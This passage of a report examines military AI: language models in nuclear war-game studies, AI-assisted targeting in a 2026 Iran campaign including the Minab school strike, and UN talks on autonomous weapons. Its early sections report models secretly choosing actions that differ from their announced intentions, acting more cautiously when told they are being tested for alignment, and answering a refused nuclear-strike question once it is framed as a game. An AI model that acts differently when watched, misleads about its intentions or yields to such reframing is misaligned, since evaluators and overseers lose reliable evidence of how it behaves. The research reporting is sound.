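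In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

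At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a game feature that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more extreme one.

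GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every time. In games with a fixed final turn, it won 75 percent and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. A tester who had tried only games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 almost too cautious. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

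*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, had less alarming results. The researchers came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that makes a language model for military use. They wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy and turned them into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They then asked each of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, every question five times.

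In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, so it is not necessarily bias.

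Models often gave different answers to the same question, which is the most useful result for anyone who reviews their advice. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and get very different recommendations, each with a plausible explanation. Consistency does not make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

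The language of the question may also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a country that competes with a rival for an invented resource and can launch a nuclear weapon in the tenth round. Only the language differed between conditions. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

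### Why a war game may not predict use as an adviser

Rates of nuclear use differ greatly between Payne's games and Jensen's questions, even though two of the model families overlap closely. The design probably explains much of the difference. Payne's models were rivals in a contest that one side had to win, and some of the storylines pushed them to act. In one game, Claude's stated reason for its aggression was that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". A model that drafts three options for an officer has no territory to lose and no final turn. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

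Multiple-choice questions also distort the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, as a human adviser might. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would have threatened nuclear force more or less often than the models did. The design of *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) could help with this, because it gives models the same briefings and choices as the human participants in crisis training exercises.

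Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. He described 32 situations, varying the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and cost. Half the time, he began the prompt with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

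With that sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 points to 7, and it fell for all 20 models. The models' apparent priorities changed too. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, as the weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall.

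The sentence is unusually blunt, and a careful tester would leave it out, but the result means a good score may partly reflect how the test is presented to the model. In the study of English and Japanese, by contrast, several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but cooperated once the researcher presented it as a move in an academic game. A war game may therefore produce recommendations that an officer who asked directly would not get.

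The versions inside Maven have their own instructions, documents and tools, so they too may behave differently. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each finished system separately. Above all, these studies test what a model would do about a threat, not whether it has identified one correctly.

### What might raise the catch rate

**Training** has the best evidence, though it is indirect. The West Point cadets take courses on AI and on military decisions, and they followed bad advice less often than civilians. But Kahn and colleagues cannot show that the courses caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, they scored higher in practice, and they took part three years after the civilians, when chatbots were familiar.

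The cadets took testing into account. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had passed extensive tests and in 4.6 percent when it had not, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Telling officers how often a tool has failed on similar targets in similar terrain could therefore be useful. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on the algorithm most. If that knowledge caused the reliance, a one-hour introduction to AI could backfire by increasing it.

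Displayed sources probably work better when the software prompts people to open them. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs get people to verify the advice for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A targeting program could require the officer to open at least one original report and record what it shows before the approval button works. Under time pressure, some officers would click through without reading, so the military would need to test whether the step improves decisions.

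A simpler version of the same idea is to have the analyst look at the picture and the main reports and record a judgment before seeing the model's. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the order helps. Recording a judgment first would also use up some of the time the software is supposed to save, so it is better suited to doubtful or high-risk targets than to all 1,000.

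The arithmetic strongly supports independent second review, but there is little direct evidence for it from military use of AI. The Patriot crew needed someone with a different radar picture more than a second person watching the same screen. Asking a second language model is cheaper, but agreement between the two models would be less informative than disagreement, because they may have learned from similar text and read the same reports.

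**Planted test errors** are false target nominations that supervisors add to the review list to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. This gives screeners regular practice at spotting a rare threat and shows supervisors who misses it. No published study seems to have tried this with officers who review AI-generated targets. A test nomination mistaken for a genuine one could lead to a real attack, so the software would have to block any attack order based on a planted target.

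Planting errors would also let supervisors measure the catch rate directly. If they inserted 50 in a month and reviewers caught 20, the catch rate for errors of that kind would be about 40 percent. Commanders could then slow the flow of nominations or add staff until the rate improved.

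## The Iran campaign as a test of human control

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The war put US targeting staff in a real situation, unlike the artificial ones used in experiments on machine advice. According to reports cited by The Decoder, it was also the first war in which the US military used AI on a large scale to select targets.

### The pace of the strikes

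US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS count that Pigman cites. Klare reports that the White House later gave a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which averages about 340 a day. None of these counts seems to come with a definition of a target, so thirteen buildings in one military compound could count as one target or thirteen.

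Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom) and ran the campaign, said in a video briefing on 11 March that AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that leaders could make better decisions faster than the enemy could react. The Pentagon was more explicit about human control in a June statement to Bloomberg, which NDTV reprinted, saying that its AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision".

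Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, told CBS News in March that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, and that the next strike could follow in under four hours. "A human is still in the loop," he said, but AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. Montgomery has no role in the campaign, and his figures are estimates. Striking most of 1,000 targets a day would exceed CSIS's range, though he may have been describing an earlier and busier week.

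Cooper was talking about who makes the decision and Montgomery about how much of the work behind it people still do, so the two admirals don't contradict each other.

### How much time each target could have had

If one desk working around the clock had approved all 1,000 targets on the first day, it would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten desks sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes per target. At the later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, one desk would have had three to five minutes per target, and ten desks would have had 29 to 48 minutes.

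These figures show only what was possible. The Pentagon has not said how many people approved targets, and much of the checking probably happened before the war. According to Albergotti, the military has built up Centcom's list of targets in Iran over decades, and military lawyers examine it. The White House total includes 1,450 industrial targets. Staff could have studied a factory for years, but not a missile launcher that appeared on the third day of the war.

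Reviewers also commonly recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 20 reviewers had each worked 12 hours a day rechecking the first 1,000 targets, they would have had about 14 minutes per target over one day, or 29 minutes over two. Either is long enough to compare a new satellite picture with an old one, if someone has supplied both.

Several people handle each target, but they don't all check the same thing. In the process Forecast International outlines, intelligence staff build the database, a "weaponeer" matches each target to a munition, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the list into orders for aircraft. The weaponeer needs to know how thick a building's walls are, not whether soldiers still use it. If the database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, everyone after the intelligence staff may do their job carefully and still pass the mistake on.

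### The school at Minab

The deadliest known mistake of the campaign happened on its first morning, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor said the school was hit at around 10:45 local time (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), about an hour after the bombing began. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the two-storey building and its grounds. The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it.

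It is unclear whether the missiles arrived together. A weapons consultant who studied the images for Reuters thought the school and the compound were hit at the same time or nearly so (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If the gap was that long, someone might have been able to look at the result of the first strike and stop the second missile.

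The most detailed counts of the dead are similar. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The research group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

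Other totals are higher. Amnesty International counts 168 dead, more than 100 of them children. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said in March that at least 175 people had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Iran has also given 168 as the number of children alone, so someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children. In March, when the United States had not confirmed a toll, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that all the figures came from the Iranian government. Airwars has since answered much of that objection by checking names and ages against open sources.

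### The unpublished investigation

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. On 4 March the military showed reporters a map of its strikes that marked Minab's location without naming the city, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said.

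Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. CNN reported in July that the military had gone months without starting the final phase of the inquiry, according to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But Bloomberg's sources said in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The two reports may refer to different parts of the investigation.

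Advisers to Hegseth told colleagues in October that the report would stay private until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the inquiry was continuing. The Atlantic reported that the government had still not explained the strike by 22 November, according to a Russian-language summary in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). No report appears to have come out since.

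A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions first, in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission concluded that US forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment.

### How the school stayed on the target list

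The error began with a record that had correctly listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier but was not updated when part of the site became a school. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

An analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main target database. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

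The New York Times reported that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019, when the playground markings were already there. Newer imagery would not necessarily have saved the school, because someone also had to look for signs of children in a place that the database listed as a military facility. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses, according to Albergotti, so a reviewer who looked up the location online could have discovered the mistake in minutes.

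A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the optional vetting of targets for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is not known whether Centcom used that vetting for Minab.

Pentagon teams that work to reduce civilian harm normally provide another check by mapping the civilians around a target and suggesting less risky ways of attacking it. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had gone from ten to one, according to Bloomberg's sources. Nobody from the teams reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. Their review was never mandatory. A team working from the same database might also have missed the school, although mapping nearby civilians requires someone to ask who is in the buildings.

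### Whether AI contributed to the error

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI, including the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*. Neither Hegseth's office nor Centcom would answer the same question from reporters. Maven's use in the campaign doesn't by itself show that it caused this error, since the wrong database entry predated the war.

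The first accounts largely cleared the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts, and he argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people can. His argument fairly describes what such software could do if someone asked it to search for schools near every target, but there is no sign that anyone did.

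The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September had worked on the investigation, so their account deserves more weight than guesses from the first weeks. They said some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Staff had entered the site into Maven with its outdated label, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier wars, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

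This is a form of automation bias. Analysts who believe that the software will warn them about old records assume that a record is current if they see no warning, and Maven apparently gave no warning about Minab.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said military users often come to expect more from a tool than its contract promises. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. Staff who expected Maven to do this in February were probably relying on a feature it did not yet have.

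On this evidence, trust in AI probably made people less likely to catch the false record, though AI did not create it. That conclusion depends on unnamed officials' descriptions of a report that nobody outside the government can read. Staff without Maven might also have missed the school, since earlier reviewers had.

No public evidence connects a language model to the error. Bloomberg's sources mentioned "artificial intelligence" in Maven but did not name Claude or any other model, and CBS News could not establish whether the military had used Claude for this strike.

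Some targeting experts want an automatic check of each target against public sources such as Google Maps, with people reviewing anything odd. This would probably have worked for a school with its own website. It would also be cheap and would not need a language model.

### The comparison with Lavender

The best-known account of hurried human review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a program called Lavender, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. Lavender used machine learning to score residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

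According to the officers, reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that Lavender was wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, based on a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, the program would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The check the officers described, confirming that a target is male, catches women whom Lavender marked by mistake. It does not catch a man who was marked because he shares a name and nickname with a fighter or uses a phone that a fighter once owned. The officers reported errors of both kinds, and spending longer on the same check would not catch them.

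The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers gave a detailed account but spoke anonymously, and outsiders have no records to check either version against.

These numbers don't apply to Iran, because Lavender scored people from patterns in their behaviour, while the Minab record described a building whose use had changed. The 86 seconds for Iran was calculated by division, while the 20 seconds is what officers reported spending. The one similarity is that in both cases people approved attacks after checks that could not reveal the error.

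### Records that would show how much control people had

An outsider would need at least four kinds of record to judge whether people controlled the strikes in Iran. The last column shows what US authorities have released.

| Record | What it could show about Minab | Released so far |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Whether anyone opened a recent image, and whether software or staff recommended the site for the first day | Nothing known |
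| Time per decision | How long each person spent on the site | Nothing official; unnamed officials say Maven cut list preparation to minutes |
| Rejections, with reasons | Whether reviewers ever removed targets because the identification was wrong | Nothing known |
| Material shown to the approver | Whether the commander saw the date of the imagery or only the label "military" | Nothing official; unnamed officials describe the outdated label |

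Israel is not known to have released such records for Lavender either. The Pentagon has mostly published counts of targets hit, which show how much force it used but not how well anyone checked the use of that force.

The records would mean little separately. If the logs showed that an officer had studied the Minab file for 20 minutes, the review would look careful even if the file never mentioned a school.

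A rejection rate alone also doesn't show how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose reviewers rejected 20 of 1,000 proposed targets, and all 20 were mistakes. They caught 80 percent of the mistakes if the list contained 25, but only 10 percent if it contained 200. Montgomery's remark that the military struck most of the targets it processed is even less informative, because a commander may pass over a correctly identified target when there are no missiles to spare.

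An independent audit could estimate how many targets were misidentified. A separate team would pick 200 of the 13,000 targets at random and identify each one again from the original sources and newer images. If it found four mistakes, the best estimate would be an error rate of 2 percent, or about 260 targets. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 650, but even that range would be much better than what the public has now.

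Some secrecy is justified, since raw logs could reveal which sensors and informants the military relies on. Publishing the typical review time and the share of targets rejected as misidentified would reveal much less. The military has been more open before. After strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said publicly that machine learning had helped identify the targets. Airwars calls this the US military's first such statement about individual strikes.

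Members of Congress can in principle see classified records, but they have had trouble observing the campaign firsthand. According to The Atlantic's account in 72news.ru, a memo of 3 March stopped military support for congressional visits to Centcom's region unless Hegseth personally approved them. The Pentagon refused Senator Chris Murphy's request to see the base in Qatar where Centcom has a headquarters.

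The report on Minab is probably the closest thing to an independent check that already exists. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the committee, though not to the public, within 30 days of declaring the investigation complete. In October the Pentagon was still calling the investigation "ongoing". The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release.

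## What other militaries do and what states have agreed

Other armed forces are buying the same kind of software as the Pentagon, often from the same American companies. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing how much control people should keep over weapons. Most of what they have agreed is voluntary, and little of it deals with software that proposes targets but leaves the attack to someone else.

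### Commercial models in other armed forces

In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir for the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. The purchase took about six months, which is fast for NATO. The announcement listed large language models among the system's tools but did not name their developers. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". The first phrase, which also appears in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, applies to any military AI, including software that identifies threats. Like the Pentagon, NATO does not define "appropriate".

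NATO members don't share all their intelligence, so a report that contradicts a summary may be stored on a national network the language model can't search.

Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 that includes AI for planning and targeting. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a Paris company, on infrastructure that France controls. Controlling the infrastructure lets France keep the logs, but it doesn't make the models' summaries more accurate. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France "refuses to entrust the decision of life or death to a machine" that escapes all human control.

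The British and French governments have published little about whether their analysts use language models to identify targets. Both countries' rules also concern weapons. A French officer who approves a target based on a Mistral summary, without checking the summary, still complies with Parly's rule because the officer has personally made the life-or-death decision.

The most detailed evidence from outside the United States concerns Israel. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the war in Gaza. The military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which staff could cross-check with Israel's own targeting systems. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which apparently used the models through Microsoft.

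An Israeli intelligence officer told the agency that software had mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a grenade launcher. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, and people who had only talked about payments could have ended up on target lists. A reviewer could catch the mistake only by going back to the Arabic, an extra step that is easy to skip when there is a Hebrew transcript to read. In another case, a system flagged about 1,000 school pupils as possible militants because they were listed in an exam spreadsheet titled "finals".

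The Israeli military has described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", including in its response to the reports about Lavender.

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the military was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers, but Anthropic had no such power on the Pentagon's classified networks.

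Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers, patents and purchasing notices. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, into an intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta can't disable copies that people have already downloaded. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is also free to download. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That speed doesn't show that the assessments were any good. Tenders show what an army wants to buy, so it is unclear how many of these tools are in service.

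China says weapons should stay under human control, but it has defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of such a weapon, including the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" and that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so a ban on these terms would require China to give up little.

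### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons law, began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It started from the ideas that hardly anyone accepts a machine using force with no human control, and that a person who presses a button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

Later writers have divided the concept up in different ways, but four parts usually appear. For a drone that hunts missile launchers, they would mean roughly this:

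- **Understanding:** the commander knows how the drone recognises a launcher, and how often it mistakes a crane lorry for one.
- **Limits:** the drone attacks only launchers, within a set area and for a set time.
- **Intervention:** someone can call off an attack before it is too late.
- **Accountability:** a particular person answers for the result.

An officer who approves trucks from a ranked list can intervene and is accountable, but may lack the necessary understanding if they have read only two sentences about each truck. Article 36's second idea therefore applies well to target nomination, even though the group was writing about weapons.

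The United States prefers the phrase "human judgment". American officials have objected that "meaningful" is vague, though their own term, "appropriate", is vague too. In papers for the UN talks, American diplomats argued that the aim is for a weapon to do what its commander intends, and that close manual control doesn't guarantee this. A gunner can have complete control of a gun and still fire at the wrong building, and automatic guidance can make an attack more accurate.

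The strike on the school at Minab supports part of the American argument. As far as is known, the missiles went where people had sent them, so nobody had lost control of a weapon. The failure was the judgment that the building was military. But Minab would also be a failure under Article 36's concept of human control, which includes having the right information. The two sides disagree less about what a commander should know than about whether a treaty should set a minimum.

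UN drafts now use the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and no longer include the word "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" at the September 2026 talks.

### What the voluntary agreements cover

The law of war applies to every weapon, whatever its software. The agreements below add political promises but no new legal duties.

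| Agreement | Who accepted it | Does it cover software that only nominates targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the US, China and Russia | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, including the US but not China or Russia | Yes |
| Summits on responsible military AI, 2023 to 2026 | About 60 states at each of the first two, 35 at the third | Yes |
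| UN General Assembly resolutions, since 2023 | Large majorities | Those on military AI do; those on autonomous weapons do not |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | The US and China | No |

One of the eleven principles in the 2019 text is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle makes humans accountable for mistakes but does little to prevent them.

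The US-led Political Declaration addresses the problem more directly. States that endorse it say they should test military AI, give it well-defined uses, and train the people who use or approve it to understand its limits and resist automation bias. An officer who relies on a language model's summary needs that training, but nobody inspects whether states provide it. An early version included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left it out.

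Support for the summits has fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the document from Seoul in 2024, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China, which had endorsed the declaration from the first summit in The Hague, did not sign. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

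The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A year later the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*. The United States joined the opponents in November 2025, when a similar draft passed the Assembly's First Committee by 156 to 5. In October 2026, 163 states on that committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but the Assembly cannot force any state to negotiate one.

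A separate series of resolutions covers all military AI. The first passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The second led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first under UN auspices on military AI. Its subject included tools for targeting and decision-making. The United States did not attend, according to Klare (2026). These talks are more relevant to the Pentagon's use of language models than the talks on autonomous weapons are, but they are at a much earlier stage.

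The US-China statement is the narrowest of the agreements. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Unlike the Seoul document, the statement does not cover actions that inform that decision, such as writing an attack warning.

### Whether the draft treaty language covers a language model

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems.

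The *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, describes such a system as combining at least one weapon with other technology. The system can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks.

A language model that ranks ten trucks for an officer falls outside this definition because it doesn't engage targets and because the officer's approval is a human intervention. That approval would still exclude it even if a lawyer counted the model, the officer's screen and the missile as one system. The draft doesn't specify what the officer must look at before approving, or for how long.

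Two explanations from the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, make other cases less clear. According to a United Nations transcript, he put them on record shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, not the purpose it was designed for. He also explained that an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets" applies to a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation, but not to a general class of objects from which the system chooses.

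On that reading, four arrangements might come out as follows:

| Arrangement | Autonomous weapon under the UN text? |
|---|---|
| A model ranks ten trucks, and an officer picks one for a missile | No |
| A model lists forty trucks, an officer accepts the list unread, and drones attack them | Unclear, because the officer may not have "determined" the group |
| An AI agent picks a truck, and a drone attacks it unless an officer objects | Yes |
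| A system can attack on its own, but the unit's rules require approval each time | Probably, because capability decides |

The second row is probably the part of the UN text that comes closest to addressing rushed approval. A government would no doubt argue that accepting a list counts as determining it, and the chair's explanation doesn't rule that out.

The UN text in the last row differs from US policy. Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon by how the military intends to use it, so a drone that could find and attack targets on its own can still count as semi-autonomous. Under the UN text, that drone would probably count as autonomous however its operators used it.

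Delegations also argued about the word "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair had put it back into the draft definition by January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Sari (2026) compares the draft with the US definition, which refers only to weapons that select and engage targets. The extra word could leave a significant gap. Suppose Maven identifies forty launchers and sends the list to a drone, which chooses among them and attacks. If the law treats the drone separately from Maven, a government could say that the drone didn't identify anything and therefore falls outside the draft definition. Treating them as one system would close this gap.

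Under the December draft, states should test weapons that meet the definition in realistic conditions, train their operators, provide controls that people can understand, and reduce automation bias. These measures would also suit a language model. The draft applies them only to weapons that meet the definition, such as an autonomous drone, but an officer approving a list of trucks probably needs them at least as much as the drone's commander, because the officer's review is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

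### How the text became weaker

A draft from November 2024 would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the drafters had replaced this prohibition with a statement that such judgement and control "is needed". Most of the measures for achieving it were ones that states "should" take.

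On 3 September 2026, in the last week of talks, the chair also took out a paragraph under which states would not make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that he removed it because he could use neither "shall" nor "should". Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

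The next day, opposition from the United States and Russia still made it doubtful that the group would agree on anything, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The group adopted a report that night, after further cuts. The report no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It still defines autonomous weapons, restricts those that can't comply with the law of war, and affirms that the law requires human control and judgment.

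Traceability would have been especially useful for AI-assisted targeting, because it lets an investigator find out which report or database entry led to an attack.

The United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. Of the clauses the group cut, this was the most relevant to target nomination. If it applied only to weapons that met the definition, it would not have covered an officer approving targets in Maven. It would still have been the first text agreed in these talks to require a person to check a machine's choice of target, and other rules could have built on it.

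Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. The report is not a treaty, so other governments could take the same position.

### What the main parties want

A week after the report, governments met to prepare for the convention's review conference, and several set out their positions in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

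The United States praised the definition and the passages on control and human judgment. It wanted the experts to spend several more years working out how existing law applies, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It did not ask for new prohibitions. More detail on existing law could help commanders decide how carefully to check a target. But the work could also delay a treaty indefinitely, since new questions about the technology will keep arising.

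Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. It agreed that human control matters but said that its specific forms "should be left up to states to decide". Under that approach, a government could count a four-second approval as human control, and nobody could show that it had broken a rule.

China supported continuing to develop rules and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say in that statement whether the rules should be binding. Britain also emphasised consensus. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. France was willing to accept negotiations or something short of them.

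Speaking for the other side, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and said another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128).

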